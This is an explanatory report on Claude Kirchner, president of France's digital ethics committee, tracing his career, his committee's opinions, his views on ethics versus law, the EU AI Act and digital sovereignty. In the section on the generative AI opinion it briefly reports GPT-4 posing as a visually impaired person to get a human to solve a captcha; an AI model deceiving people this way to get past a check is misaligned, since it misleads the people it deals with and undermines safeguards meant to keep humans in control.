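# Claude Kirchner's public statements on AI ethics, governance and regulation

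## Who Claude Kirchner is and in what capacity he speaks

Claude Kirchner is a French computer scientist. Since February 2025 he has been president of France's national consultative committee on digital ethics (CCNEN), which advises public authorities on ethical questions raised by digital technology, including artificial intelligence. From December 2019 he directed its predecessor, the national pilot committee on digital ethics (CNPEN). He defines digital ethics as reflection on human conduct and the values behind it, applied to digital science, technology and uses. Digital ethics in this sense is not a body of rules, and neither committee has had the power to make rules.

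Kirchner has written and spoken for years about how France and Europe should govern these technologies. But committees of 20 or more people produced much of what circulates under his name, so a reader who wants to know his own views has to separate them from the committees'.

### From program proofs to research ethics

Kirchner took his state doctorate at the University of Nancy in 1985 and made his career at Inria, the French national institute for research in digital science and technology. The biography printed with the abstract of his seminar talk *Pourquoi l'éthique du numérique ?* (2020) describes his subject as the logical and semantic foundations of reliable and secure digital systems. Most of the 137 items on his page in the open archive HAL belong to that subject. Many concern rewriting, a method of computing in which a program replaces one expression with another according to explicit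 rules. Because the rules are explicit, a mathematician can prove things about what the program will do. Kirchner and his co-authors used the method for automated proofs and for access control, the policies about who may read or change which data. Very few of the items concern machine learning, the technique behind most current AI. His authority on AI comes from knowing what it takes to guarantee the behaviour of software, not from building the systems now under debate.

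Kirchner came to ethics while working in research management. He ran Inria's Bordeaux centre from 2008 to 2010 and was the institute's scientific director until 2014. According to Max Dauchet, a colleague from those years, writing in Germain, Kirchner and Tessier's *Pour une éthique du numérique* (2022), a book by members of the pilot committee, Inria and the CNRS, the national centre for scientific research, ran parallel studies of ethics in computing around 2010, and Kirchner coordinated the one at Inria. (Kirchner (2020), in *The French National Pilot Committee for Digital Ethics*, dates the joint presentation of the results to January 2009.) Both studies recommended following the path that the life sciences had taken, and the two organisations chose to set up one shared ethics committee.

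That committee, CERNA, began work in 2012 as a commission on the ethics of digital research, shared by France's public research bodies. Dauchet, who chaired it for six years, admits that it struggled at first to produce opinions because the subjects interested fewer people then and were less clearly defined. Kirchner chaired it from 2018 to 2020, according to CCNEN's *Le Président de la République nomme Claude Kirchner* (2025), the press release on his appointment. From 2012 to 2018 he chaired COERLE, the committee that assesses the legal and ethical risks of Inria's own research. He also sat on the CCNE, France's national ethics committee for the life sciences and health, until 2023.

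He also currently sits on the ethics and scientific committee of Viginum, the state agency that watches for foreign digital interference in French public debate, and on the foresight committee of the CNIL, France's data protection authority.

### The pilot committee

CERNA spoke to researchers. In a 2018 report on AI strategy, the mathematician Cédric Villani and his team called for a committee that would speak to the whole country. In the version on AI for Humanity, the strategy's website, they observed that the large AI companies were founding their own ethics think tanks, and they proposed a national advisory committee on digital technology and AI, modelled on the CCNE. In July 2019 the prime minister, Édouard Philippe, asked the CCNE's president, the immunologist Jean-François Delfraissy, to set up such a committee as an experiment. It first met that December, under the CCNE's authority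 and on its premises, with Kirchner as director.

The pilot committee had 27 members, all volunteers. Kirchner's slides from November 2020 list computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers, economists, doctors and engineers, along with an entrepreneur, a historian, a member of parliament and a member of the CNIL. The prime minister submitted three subjects to the committee: chatbots, automated cars, and AI in medical diagnosis. Kirchner (2020) explained in *The French National Committee for Digital Ethics* that it could also take up other subjects.

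The committee took up subjects either on its own initiative or when a public authority sent it a question, known as a *saisine* (referral). On 24 March 2020, seven days after the first Covid lockdown began, it chose to examine the sudden growth in the use of digital technology, and it published a first bulletin on 7 April. On 30 April the government asked it about the digital tools planned for the end of the lockdown, including contact tracing, and received an opinion on 14 May. These responses were exceptionally quick. The opinion on medical diagnosis, by contrast, was one of the three original referrals and is dated 24 November 2022 in the CCNE's *Rapport d'activité* for 2023 and 2024.

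An opinion, or *avis*, is published, non-binding advice. In the April 2020 bulletin, for instance, the committee recommended that telecommunications operators lift the limits on low-capacity subscriptions during the crisis and that towns offer digital tools in safe places, with someone to help. Operators and mayors were free to ignore both recommendations. Kirchner wrote of the effect of such work, "Good impacts but can (should!) be better", on his closing slide for an audience of European ethics councils in November 2020.

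### The permanent committee

In February 2020 Kirchner expected the pilot committee to recommend the form of a permanent body early in 2021. In the manifesto at the end of the 2022 book, the pilot committee's members were still calling for one urgently. The government created it by decree on 23 May 2024, by which time the pilot committee had issued nine opinions, some of them jointly with the CCNE. In its press release, the new committee, which then called itself C.C.N.E. du Numérique (2024), mentioned all three of the original subjects, as well as generative AI, facial recognition, metaverses and health data platforms. It presented France as the first nation with such a national body, whereas Dauchet had written more carefully two years earlier that France was among the first.

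It took more than fifteen months after the decree to fill all the committee's seats. President Emmanuel Macron appointed Kirchner in February 2025 for a three-year term, renewable once. That spring, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and the Cour de cassation, its highest court for civil and criminal cases, each chose one of the 20 other members. The prime minister, François Bayrou, named the remaining 18 on 4 September 2025.

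Article 1 of the decree gives the committee three tasks: issuing recommendations and opinions for public authorities, running public events and debates, and contributing to international discussion, notably through exchanges with similar bodies abroad. Kirchner (2025) reproduced the article in *Libertés de penser et de s'exprimer*, for an audience at the medical research institute Inserm. The president of the Republic, ministers, universities and recognised charitable foundations are among those who may refer a question to the committee, which may also take up questions on its own initiative.

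Government ministers proposed seven of the committee's 20 members, and academies, research organisations and higher education proposed six, according to the Journal officiel's *Décret du 4 septembre 2025 portant nomination au Comité consultatif national d'éthique* (2025). The CCNE, the CNIL and the national digital council proposed one each. The two civil society seats went to the public affairs director of a mutual insurer and to a magistrate, according to the short biographies in CCNEN's *Le Comité consultatif national d'éthique du numérique annonce la nomination* (2025). The committee has no member of parliament, although the pilot committee had one.

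At least seven of the 20 members of the group Kirchner presides over had already worked on its predecessor's texts. Raja Chatila, Emmanuel Didier, Éric Germain, Alexei Grinbaum and Catherine Tessier wrote chapters for the 2022 book, and Serena Villata and Célia Zolynski helped to lead the drafting of the pilot committee's opinion on metaverses.

Members receive no pay, and article 1 of the decree provides for their full independence, but that independence is less secure than the text suggests. The head of state chooses the president, ministers propose the largest group of members, and the committee depends on the CCNE for its administration and budget. Debaets, Palma-Amalric and Schmitz, in *Autorités administratives indépendantes et libertés. Actualités de l'année 2024*, count the CCNE itself among the bodies that define themselves as independent although they are missing from the list of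 independent authorities in the law of 20 January 2017. A government can also amend a decree without a vote in parliament, which it could not do with a statute. None of this is evidence that a minister has pressured anyone.

### His public statements since 2019

Kirchner spoke about the governance of digital technology before he led a national committee. On 4 June 2019 he, Germain and the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia appeared for CERNA before an inquiry on digital sovereignty. The Sénat published the hearing.

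His article on the new committee appeared on 25 February 2020 on AI-Regulation.com, the site of an academic chair on AI law. In April he signed the preface to the first Covid bulletin, *Réflexions et points d'alerte sur les enjeux d'éthique du numérique*. He addressed the European ethics councils on 18 or 19 November and a Franco-African research seminar on 25 November. On 1 December he spoke at a CNRS seminar on where and how to think about digital ethics and contribute to it. The article *Pour un numérique fraternel* ("For a fraternal digital world") appeared in the *Revue Quart Monde* in 2021, and the co-edited book followed in February 2022.

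As president he made short statements to the press on 26 February and 9 September 2025, and on 15 October he gave the talk at Inserm, on neurotechnology and freedom of thought. Organisers listed him as chair of the afternoon session, which covered regulation in Europe and the United States, at Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *IA compagnons* (2026), a conference on 19 January about AI companions, chatbots that people use for company or emotional support. That listing doesn't show what he thinks of such products. The think tank Renaissance Numérique (2026) drew up its own charter of professional ethics after what it calls an in-depth reflection with him, so the charter is not a statement by him either.

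The Inserm slides include a timeline of how the permanent committee came about. One entry, "Tribune Le Monde", refers to an op-ed in the newspaper, but Kirchner gave neither its title nor its signatories. The later part of the timeline lists six years and six events, and five of the events have known dates between 2018 and 2025, which leaves 2017 for the op-ed. Kirchner evidently considers it part of the committee's history, but its inclusion does not show that he wrote it, so its opinions cannot be attributed to him.

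### Whose words they are

The texts that Kirchner wrote in his own name are the best evidence of his views. His February 2020 article ends with a notice that its statements "are attributable only to the author". The site added the notice to protect itself and its partners, but it also means that Kirchner alone is responsible for the wording, even where he sets out the committee's aims. The abstract of the seminar talk and his chapter in the 2022 book have the same standing. In the chapter, he argues that humans and digital systems both process information and that people must question, and keep control of, how the two combine.

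His statements as president are also his own, but he made them while an institution was being launched. In February 2025 he called digital ethics a vehicle of trust, social cohesion and competitiveness. In September he said ethics helps progress and is the opposite of a brake. These lines are weak evidence of how he would settle a real conflict between ethics and competitiveness, because people don't use press releases to air doubts. The rest of those press releases is not his. The claim that ethics and competitiveness reinforce each other comes from the unsigned part of the February text, where Delfraissy also described ethics as a lever of influence and sovereignty.

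The committee adopts its opinions as a group. A working group, sometimes with outside experts, prepares the text, and the full committee discusses it. Kirchner need not be among the drafters. Pascal Guitton led the work on the metaverse opinion with Villata and Zolynski, and a group on European and international relations prepared the reply to the European Commission's white paper on AI, as CNPEN (2022) recorded in a summary of its first months. An opinion shows what some two dozen people could agree on. As director, Kirchner probably did not object strongly to many of them, but committee members usually have to compromise to reach agreement, and the published opinions do not show what compromises he made.

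Several documents mix these kinds. The 2022 book has 14 individual contributions, five texts that grew out of referrals and self-referrals, and a manifesto that the members signed. Kirchner alone signs the preface to the Covid bulletin, but he writes "we" throughout, and the recommendations that follow are the committee's. Most of his November 2020 slides repeat those recommendations; the history at the start and the remarks at the end are his own. Cairn.info's *Claude Kirchner* page counts 23 articles and two books under his name, with Delfraissy, Germain and Tessier among the co-authors, but does not separate essays from committee texts.

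Kirchner gave the Inserm talk as president. In it he mentioned a joint working group of the CCNE and his own committee on brain-machine interfaces, with Tessier as one of its two rapporteurs. The dilemmas he then put to the audience, about massive influence on what people think and about machines that might one day read thoughts, were his own, and he left most of them open.

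## Ethics as advice to lawmakers, not a replacement for law

In his February 2020 article, four years before the EU adopted its AI Act, Kirchner wrote, "Ethics is not law". He saw the two as related, but thought they could follow different paths and reach opposite views. Politicians make laws and regulations independently, and the role of ethics is to give them an analysis of the values at stake. In Kirchner's scheme, a lawmaker can hear that analysis and reject it without this counting as a failure. He did not think the arrangement was specific to computing, since he called the discussion between ethics and law universal.

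### What he means by ethics

The scheme depends on a narrow meaning of "ethics". In an interview of May 2025, part of which appears in Renaissance Numérique's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2025), Kirchner added a purpose to his usual definition, saying that people reflect on conduct and values in order to establish a doctrine and a science of morals. He then distinguished ethics from related concepts. Morality often belongs to a particular society or religion, and it prescribes conduct. Deontology is a profession's set of rules, such as the Hippocratic oath for doctors. Integrity is closer to honesty. He also said he could never stress enough that ethics is not compliance.

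Kirchner pointed out that the English word "ethics" covers the study of morals, a person's moral choices, and sets of professional rules, which French speakers call *déontologie*. He described this as a real challenge in talking to English speakers. In his vocabulary, a company's list of "AI ethics principles" is closer to *déontologie*.

The 2022 book gives law a larger role in ethical thinking than his article did. In their introduction, Germain and colleagues report Gwendal Le Grand's point that people first approached the social questions raised by digital innovation through law, and that ethical reflection came later to complement and stimulate it. Caroline Martin, another contributor, argued that law in turn helps organise ethical reflection around the person and individual freedoms. This makes sense in Europe, where privacy and non-discrimination are already legal rights. Ethics then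 has most to add when two protected values conflict, or when a technology raises a question that no legislator has faced.

### Why digital technology strains the arrangement

Kirchner thought the speed of deployment made lawmaking harder. Developers can release an application to millions or even billions of people while a parliament is still working out what it does. He also cited "the fact that code is law", a phrase he took from the American law professor Lawrence Lessig.

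Lessig used "code" to mean the software and hardware that make cyberspace what it is, and he argued that this code regulates behaviour there. Lessig (2000), in *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, started from TCP/IP, the internet's basic protocols. Networks that use them exchange data without identifying the content or the sender. This makes it hard for a government to censor speech, and just as hard for it to act against child pornography. Both effects follow from engineers' choices, not from a legislature's vote, and other engineers can reverse them by building new layers on top.

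For example, a website for adults could accept a certificate that confirms only the visitor's age, or require one that also reveals name, address and citizenship. Both designs keep children out, but only the first protects privacy. The people who write the code decide which one to build, and Lessig expected them to leave privacy out unless the market or the law gave them a reason to include it.

Kirchner also discussed de facto standards, which are technical choices that become rules because so many people use them. In the digital field, he wrote, they "impose themselves on normalization [formal standard-setting], regulation and even law". He gave no example, but Lessig's certificates can serve as one. If every large website had adopted the certificate that reveals everything, a parliament that later preferred the narrow one could still require it, but it would have to make millions of people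 and firms replace a working system.

Lessig and Kirchner drew different conclusions from similar diagnoses. Lessig wanted citizens to test code against constitutional values, as they test the acts of Congress. When RealJukebox, a program for copying music, turned out to be secretly reporting on its users to its maker, he proposed that the law treat personal data as the individual's property, so that taking it without permission would be theft. Kirchner concluded that ethics should give lawmakers "reflection and value-based analyses" of digital systems and their potential uses.

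His premises support a stronger conclusion than that. If a standard can become established before parliament acts, advice to parliament may also come too late, and the product's designers need it most. Kirchner's article partly addresses this problem. He wanted the pilot committee to inform companies and individuals too, and an ethicist who studies potential uses can start before a product reaches the market. But a company that profits from a design has no obligation to follow the advice.

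### Information and the ranking of values

Kirchner argued that digital technology needs an ethics of its own because of the role of information, which he considered as important as matter, energy or life. He wrote that humans are "biological information processing systems", although they are not only that. Computers also process information, so humans and computers interact and combine, and people need to think about the values that these interactions carry.

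Kirchner argued that the machines, protocols and algorithms inside digital objects embed values and design choices. He asked what these are, how designers implement them and "who has decided about their hierarchy?" Such a hierarchy might rank convenience above privacy, and most users never see it.

In the 2025 interview, Kirchner gave the example of a talking Barbie doll that asked children their name, favourite school subject and favourite restaurant. The system recorded the conversations for later analysis, notably to target advertising, and a doll left on an armchair could pick up the whole family's talk. In the terms of the 2020 article, somebody had ranked advertising above a family's privacy. Kirchner was more permissive about adults. He reminded people who might put an Alexa speaker on the bedside table that it contains a microphone, but said that anyone who knows this is free to do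 as they like. The doll did not meet even that condition, because children, and often their parents, did not know about the recordings.

In the abstract of his November 2020 seminar talk, Kirchner claimed only that digital ethics takes in the ethical thought of earlier centuries but has some special features because it concerns information itself. Information alone does not quite distinguish digital technology from earlier technology, since newspapers and billboards also carry information and reflect somebody's ranking of values. But a newspaper cannot respond to each reader and change its contents accordingly. The computer scientist Gilles Dowek described the difference more precisely in the 2022 book, where he argued that digital ethics has to study tensions between the moral values of human beings and the values found in a programmed object.

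### Free expression against free thought

Kirchner applied this way of thinking in his Inserm talk of October 2025, where he began with two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights. Article 9 protects freedom of thought, conscience and religion, including the freedom to change one's religion or belief and to manifest it alone or with others. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and communicate information and ideas without interference by public authorities and regardless of borders, though states may license broadcasters and cinemas.

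He then described how freedom of expression can damage freedom of thought. An entity that fills a person's information space with slanted messages, possibly in enormous numbers, is expressing itself, but that person then finds it hard to think freely. Digital technology can make this very effective, even across a large population. Kirchner asked how to manage this risk across the whole range from nudging, which steers people's choices without forbidding any of them, to outright influence.

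Before posing the question, he listed some human weaknesses that such an entity could exploit. People tend to trust a result because a machine calculated it and to assume that a speaker is sincere, and false information can leave them with real memories. His example was an experiment by Bailenson, Iyengar and colleagues (2008), *Facial similarity between voters and candidates causes influence*. They used morphing software to make candidates' faces subtly resemble those of more than 1,000 voters across the United States. In three studies of separate elections over three years, they compared the effect of a similar face with the effects of familiarity, party, gender and positions on issues. They concluded that voters base their decisions partly on facial similarity, even in high-profile elections.

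The candidates included George Bush and John Kerry in one study and Charlie Crist and Jim Davis in another, according to Good Authority's *Do voters choose candidates who look like them*. The third study used eight possible 2008 presidential contenders, four from each party, some much better known than others. The participants did not know the pictures had been altered. Good Authority's commentator found the results interesting but thought they also showed important limits on how far a candidate's looks can sway votes and elections.

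The experiment only partly fits Kirchner's dilemma. It is good evidence that a sender can influence people by secretly tailoring an image to each of them, but it didn't test flooding, because the researchers varied the faces and not the number of messages.

The Convention helps with the dilemma more than his slides suggest, because it protects freedom of thought more strongly than freedom of expression. The Constitutional Court of Bosnia and Herzegovina's *Article 9 of the ECHR* reproduces a second paragraph that Kirchner left out. Under it, states may limit the manifestation of beliefs, by law and where necessary in a democratic society, but not thought itself. Article 10 also has a second paragraph missing from the slide, which lets states restrict expression on similar conditions, including to protect the rights of others. A legislature can therefore restrain a sender to protect a listener's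 freedom to think. It still has to decide, without a threshold from either the Convention or Kirchner, when persuasion of the kind every advertiser and election campaign practises becomes an attack on that freedom.

One of Kirchner's slides wrongly attributes the Convention's words on free expression to Article 10 of the United Nations' *Universal Declaration of Human Rights*. In the Declaration, Article 10 is about a fair hearing before a court, and freedom of expression comes in Article 19. Article 19, as reproduced by the free-speech organisation Index on Censorship, protects the freedom "to hold opinions without interference", whoever interferes, while the passage from the Convention mentions only interference by public authorities. Article 19 would have suited Kirchner's argument better, since the entity in his dilemma could well be a private company, although the Declaration, unlike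 the Convention, is not a binding treaty.

Another French advisory body has answered part of the question he left open. In June 2026 the national consultative commission on human rights, CNCDH (2026), called the dominant ways of designing digital services toxic and supported a right not to be disturbed online. It wanted providers to bear full responsibility and lawmakers to strengthen the rules, against the trend towards deregulation. The commission's advice is not binding either, so an advisory role does not by itself explain Kirchner's restraint. He may have held back because his own committee had been complete for little more than a month and he did not want to commit it to a position.

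Kirchner was firmer about machines that read thoughts, concluding that this was "Evidemment à réglementer : comment ?" (obviously to be regulated: how?). He said that by combining neural and digital techniques, people can now envisage automated access, perhaps only partial, to the *for intérieur*, the mental space in which a person thinks. Such access would compromise the privacy of the mind and with it the freedom to think. It could also be useful in some circumstances, and he asked which ones and who should carry it out.

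That line follows the arrangement he described in 2020: he reflects, concludes that a rule is necessary, and leaves its content to others. It fits less well with the 2025 interview, where he said that ethics is reflective and descriptive and that morality prescribes, because "Obviously to be regulated" is a prescription. A legislator drafting a bill would also need answers to his questions about which uses and users to permit, and the slides contain none.

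### Whether ethics helps a company compete

As president, Kirchner has told the press that ethics aids progress and competitiveness. He already held a version of this view in November 2020, when he wrote in the abstract of his seminar talk that ethics was rightly becoming a competitive argument in business. He also wrote there that the renewed interest in ethics was sometimes "quelque peu opportuniste" (somewhat opportunistic). The two remarks are compatible, since one company can profit from honest reflection while another fakes it. But he offered no way to tell such companies apart and no evidence that the honest ones do better.

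Trust is the most likely link between ethics and profit, and Kirchner put it first in his statement of February 2025. People prefer services they trust, so a company that deserves trust should win customers, but only if they can see the difference. Parents who did not know that a doll recorded their children had no reason to pay more for one that didn't, and a company that made such a doll would have given up advertising income for nothing. Once American campaigners had publicised the problem under the slogan "Hell no Barbie!", a manufacturer could advertise that its doll kept no recordings. A law that imposed the same limits on every manufacturer would also remove the competitive disadvantage.

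Whether his claim about progress holds depends on what "progress" means. In September 2025 CCNEN quoted him as saying that digital innovations should benefit everyone and respect humanist values. If that is progress, ethics helps it almost by definition, even when a company drops a product as a result. If progress means bringing innovations to market faster, ethics must sometimes slow it down, because a committee that reflects on an innovation must be able to conclude "no".

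Critics suspect that much corporate ethics is of that kind. They call it ethics-washing when a firm talks about ethics to reassure the public or to put off binding rules. In *Enjeux éthiques situés de l'IA*, Zacklad and Rouvroy take up this criticism of "ethical AI" and find some of the talk about AI and ethics rather incantatory, including the Villani report, which led to Kirchner's pilot committee. In their view, ethicists too often accept a technology as a given and then try to soften its effects. When an algorithm discriminates against minorities, for instance, the usual response is to put legal limits on automated decisions and to make the algorithm easier to explain. Zacklad and Rouvroy would first dispute the belief that the data were objective.

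Kirchner's question about who ranked the values can lead to the same kind of dispute, and the pilot committee sometimes pursued it. In its work on automated cars, the committee questioned the usual reasons for promoting them, including road safety and environmental benefits, instead of simply accepting that the cars were coming and looking for ways to limit the harm.

Kirchner's co-editor Éric Germain, a historian and anthropologist of religions, also warned against a marketing ethics designed to reassure, according to the summary of his chapter in the introduction to the 2022 book, which Germain and colleagues, including Kirchner, signed. They write that real ethical reflection offers a freedom that is uncomfortable but precious. This is hard to reconcile with the press statements of 2025, in which Kirchner promised trust and competitiveness and did not mention discomfort.

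The best reply that can be drawn from Kirchner's texts starts from his definition of ethics as reflection. Under that definition, publishing a charter or passing an audit does not prove that a company has reflected, because those belong to deontology and compliance. And if ethics is not law, reflection does not exempt a company from binding rules. Kirchner's position on thought reading supports this reply, because he thought reflection justified regulation in that case.

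However, a definition doesn't stop people from misusing the word, especially in English, where Kirchner says "ethics" can mean a set of rules. His questions from 2020 would be a better safeguard. A company could state which values its product embeds, who ranked them and how the designers applied the ranking. It could also say what it changed after thinking about the matter, which would be hard for a company that only wanted to reassure people. But a company can decline to answer unless a law compels it to.

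## The EU AI Act and France's role in Europe and the world

The EU AI Act requires companies to answer some questions about their products, but not who ranked the values in them. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. It bans nine practices because their risk is unacceptable, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that scores exams, sorts job applications or helps decide who gets a loan. Companies may sell them only if the systems meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. For limited-risk systems, the main duty is openness. For example, companies must tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. The Act does not regulate the remaining systems. A separate chapter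 covers general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini. Their providers must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers of the most advanced models must also deal with risks such as harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

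The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The first eight bans have applied since February 2025. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The ninth ban, which took effect on 2 December, covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent (European Commission, 2026, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*).

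The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law dated 8 July and known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked two European standards bodies for such standards in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's briefing *AI Act* (2025, since updated). The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It refers companies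 to a code of practice instead, which does not give them the same presumption.

Kirchner warned in 2020 that de facto standards can get ahead of formal ones, and the postponement leaves another sixteen months for that to happen. Companies that sell software for sorting job applications are already deciding what it records and how fully it explains a rejection. By December 2027, many employers may have built their hiring around those decisions.

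### What the pilot committee said about European rules

Under Kirchner, the pilot committee took part in the European debate before there was a draft law. In February 2020 the Commission published a white paper on AI and invited comments. The committee's reply fills 24 pages of CNPEN's *Synthèse des contributions* (2020), a collection of the committee's early texts. Its three parts cover an "ecosystem of excellence", an "ecosystem of trust", and safety and liability for AI, connected objects and robots. Nearly half the pages are about trust, the heading under which the Commission discussed future regulation. These headings come from the Commission's consultation, so they are weak evidence of the committee's own priorities.

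On 20 February 2023, less than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Jean-Noël Barrot, the minister for digital transition and telecommunications, asked the committee for an opinion on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. The committee adopted it on 30 June, just after the European Parliament voted on its version of the Act and before the final negotiations. Kirchner was more involved in this opinion than in many others, as he belonged to the small working group behind CNPEN's *Systèmes d’intelligence artificielle générative* (2023), under three co-rapporteurs, Raja Chatila, Laurence Devillers and Alexei Grinbaum.

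The committee found the draft Act confusing. The Commission's 2021 proposal had defined only AI systems. In 2022 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, added "general-purpose AI systems", and in 2023 the Parliament added "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many different tasks. The committee wanted lawmakers to clarify how these categories differed. It also wanted rules flexible enough for new developments and firm enough to protect fundamental rights.

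CNPEN's most important recommendation on the Act was to treat generative AI systems, and any foundation model placed on the market, as high-risk. It made an exception for models that developers release openly under a non-commercial licence. The law would not count such a release as placing a product on the market, but the developers would still have to evaluate the model and be transparent about it. In its press release of 5 July, which has the same title as the opinion, CNPEN said more softly that it "tended" to consider such models high-risk.

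The exception came from the committee's belief that openness helps outsiders find a model's flaws and encourages competition. The committee also knew the argument that openness can enable misuse. In 2019 OpenAI worried that people might use GPT-2 to generate disinformation, so it held back the full version until others reproduced its performance about six months later. The committee therefore wanted developers to consider possible misuse before an open release. But a non-commercial licence does little to stop misuse, since its terms will not deter someone who wants to spread disinformation, and the model can do the same things whether or not its developer charges for it.

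The committee also wanted the law to hold liable both the providers of foundation models and the companies that deploy applications built on them. It called for an agency to monitor generative AI, a "sovereign" centre for research and training on AI and society, and a way of measuring the environmental impact of models. It advised companies and public authorities to be careful about how fast they adopted the technology. But it warned developers against "overpolicing" their models and said they should not alter the generated language more than necessary, in particular for regulatory or ideological reasons.

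The committee also wanted the law to require watermarks, hidden patterns in generated text that let software recognise its origin. A language model chooses each fragment of text from several probable ones, and a developer can bias those choices slightly so that they form a regular pattern. The committee admitted that two of its demands were hard to reconcile: that a watermark survive attempts to remove it, and that a single program be able to detect every manufacturer's watermarks. It still recommended making watermarks mandatory and asked for more research.

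The EU's rules match some of this advice, though the advice may not have influenced them. The Act regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities rather than classifying them as high-risk. Its rules on marking are closer to what the committee wanted. Since August 2026 the Act has required machine-readable marks on AI-generated images, video and audio, as Xinhua reported. Certain providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

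Lawmakers took the possibility of losing control of AI more seriously than the committee did. The Act requires providers of the most advanced models to plan for it. In its opinion, the committee described artificial general intelligence, AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence, as an unattainable horizon. It said that talk of such AI let the creators of ChatGPT avoid concrete problems while strengthening their position in international debates on regulation. The committee did discuss unexpected abilities in large models, and recommended that developers test for them before release and publish the results. But when GPT-4 posed as a person with poor eyesight to get someone to solve a captcha for it, the committee treated this as an "illusion" of lying.

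Kirchner has no known public position on the Act in his own name. His February 2020 article appeared fourteen months before the Commission proposed the law, and his 2025 press statements are about ethics in general. It would be wrong to treat the committee's recommendation on high-risk models as his own position, because even the committee gave two versions of it within a week, one stronger than the other.

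### Too much law or too little enforcement

In an open letter at the end of June 2023, more than 150 executives from European companies, including Airbus, Renault and Siemens, said that the Parliament's draft would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. They objected above all to the rules for foundation models, arguing that compliance costs and liability risks would drive innovative companies and investors out of Europe. They wanted the law to state broad principles and an expert regulator to work out the details. The pilot committee adopted its opinion at almost the same time and recommended a stricter category for foundation models.

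The lawyer Vera Lúcia Raposo still holds a version of the companies' view. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026), she argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much, especially of high-risk systems. She considers the changes made in 2026 more cosmetic than real because they only give the EU more time. French senators, by contrast, urged Europe that year not to retreat from enforcing the Act.

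The postponement is unlikely to satisfy either camp. Companies will still face demanding rules for high-risk systems in December 2027. Until then, anyone whose job application an AI system rejects will have to rely on older laws, which the Commission itself considers insufficient for the problems AI brings.

The companies' argument is strongest for small European developers, who have fewer lawyers than Google and must spread the cost of compliance over fewer customers. It is weaker for foreign competition inside Europe, because the Act also binds American and Chinese companies that sell there. Kirchner's claim that ethics makes companies more competitive doesn't settle the matter, because the executives were complaining about compliance, which he distinguishes from ethics.

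### Sovereignty before the Sénat

Both the executives and the pilot committee appealed to sovereignty. Kirchner had explained four years earlier what he meant by the word. At the Sénat inquiry's hearing on 4 June 2019, he, Ganascia and Germain testified under oath on behalf of CERNA, which had published a report on sovereignty in the digital age the previous October.

He told the senators that sovereignty historically meant a ruler's control over such things as borders, the army, the police and the currency. Digital technology has given part of that control to others. Facial recognition contributes to security, for example, but the companies that control its algorithms and data are often multinational, and their strategies may not match any country's. Cryptocurrencies do not depend on a state. Air traffic controllers can work hundreds of kilometres from the runway. In farming, data can show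 when to harvest, but not everyone has access to it.

Kirchner then argued that ethics depends on sovereignty in two ways. People need freedom of thought and action, and access to knowledge, before they can reflect on ethical questions. They also need enough control to act on their conclusions. A hospital might decide, for instance, that its patients' records should never leave France, but it cannot ensure this if a foreign supplier chooses where to store them.

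His main example was a few days old. On the Friday before the hearing, the IEEE, a professional association based in New York with about 460,000 members in 160 countries, had announced that employees of the Chinese company Huawei could no longer review papers submitted to its journals. It did so because of American trade measures, although these reviewers belonged to the association as individual scientists. After strong protests over the weekend, it withdrew the decision on the Monday. Kirchner called this a typical case of a lack of scientific sovereignty, because the association had consulted no scientists beforehand. In his account, however, the scientific community's protest reversed the decision without help from any state, so the remedy was not sovereignty in the usual sense.

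Kirchner was not asking France to build everything itself. Ganascia told the senators that a French operating system would be counterproductive because few people would use it, and Kirchner suggested that homomorphic encryption could make some "sovereign machines" unnecessary. A hospital could encrypt a patient's age and cholesterol level and send them to a computer anywhere in the world, which would calculate with the encrypted values and return a result that only the hospital could decrypt. Gérard Longuet, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether France could then use global systems and still control its data. Kirchner said yes, but added that the method needed a great deal of computing power and worked only for simple operations such as multiplication and subtraction. Even a perfected version would protect only the secrecy of the data, since the owner of the distant computer could still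 raise the price or switch off the service.

Another senator, Hugues Saury, asked whether Europe could remain competitive while holding to its strong values. The published record contains no reply from Kirchner, though he answered the same question confidently as president in 2025.

### From sovereignty to strategic autonomy

Eight months after the hearing, Kirchner wrote that the internet tends to make geographical frontiers disappear. He saw national sovereignty becoming a "historical notion" and "new notions of strategic autonomy" taking its place, which included individual, technological, economic and educational sovereignty. His position had changed only partly since 2019, when he had already used the words "strategic autonomy" before the senators for the power that rulers once held and new entities now share. He no longer assumed that the state is the natural owner of that power.

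The word "autonomy" suits his argument about ethics, which requires only that people be able to think and act on their conclusions. A researcher, a hospital or a country can have that ability to different degrees and can depend on others without losing it altogether. But the list leaves open whose autonomy comes first. A government that requires a company to store all health data in France increases the country's autonomy but may reduce that of a French patient who wants to use a foreign service. The inquiry's president had raised this difficulty in 2019, when he told the three witnesses that national, corporate and individual sovereignty were hard to reconcile.

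Kirchner wrote that digital ethics and law could no longer escape globalisation, so the pilot committee should work with similar committees in other countries on the basis of what they had in common. It had already made contact with several institutions. International exchange later became one of the permanent committee's official tasks.

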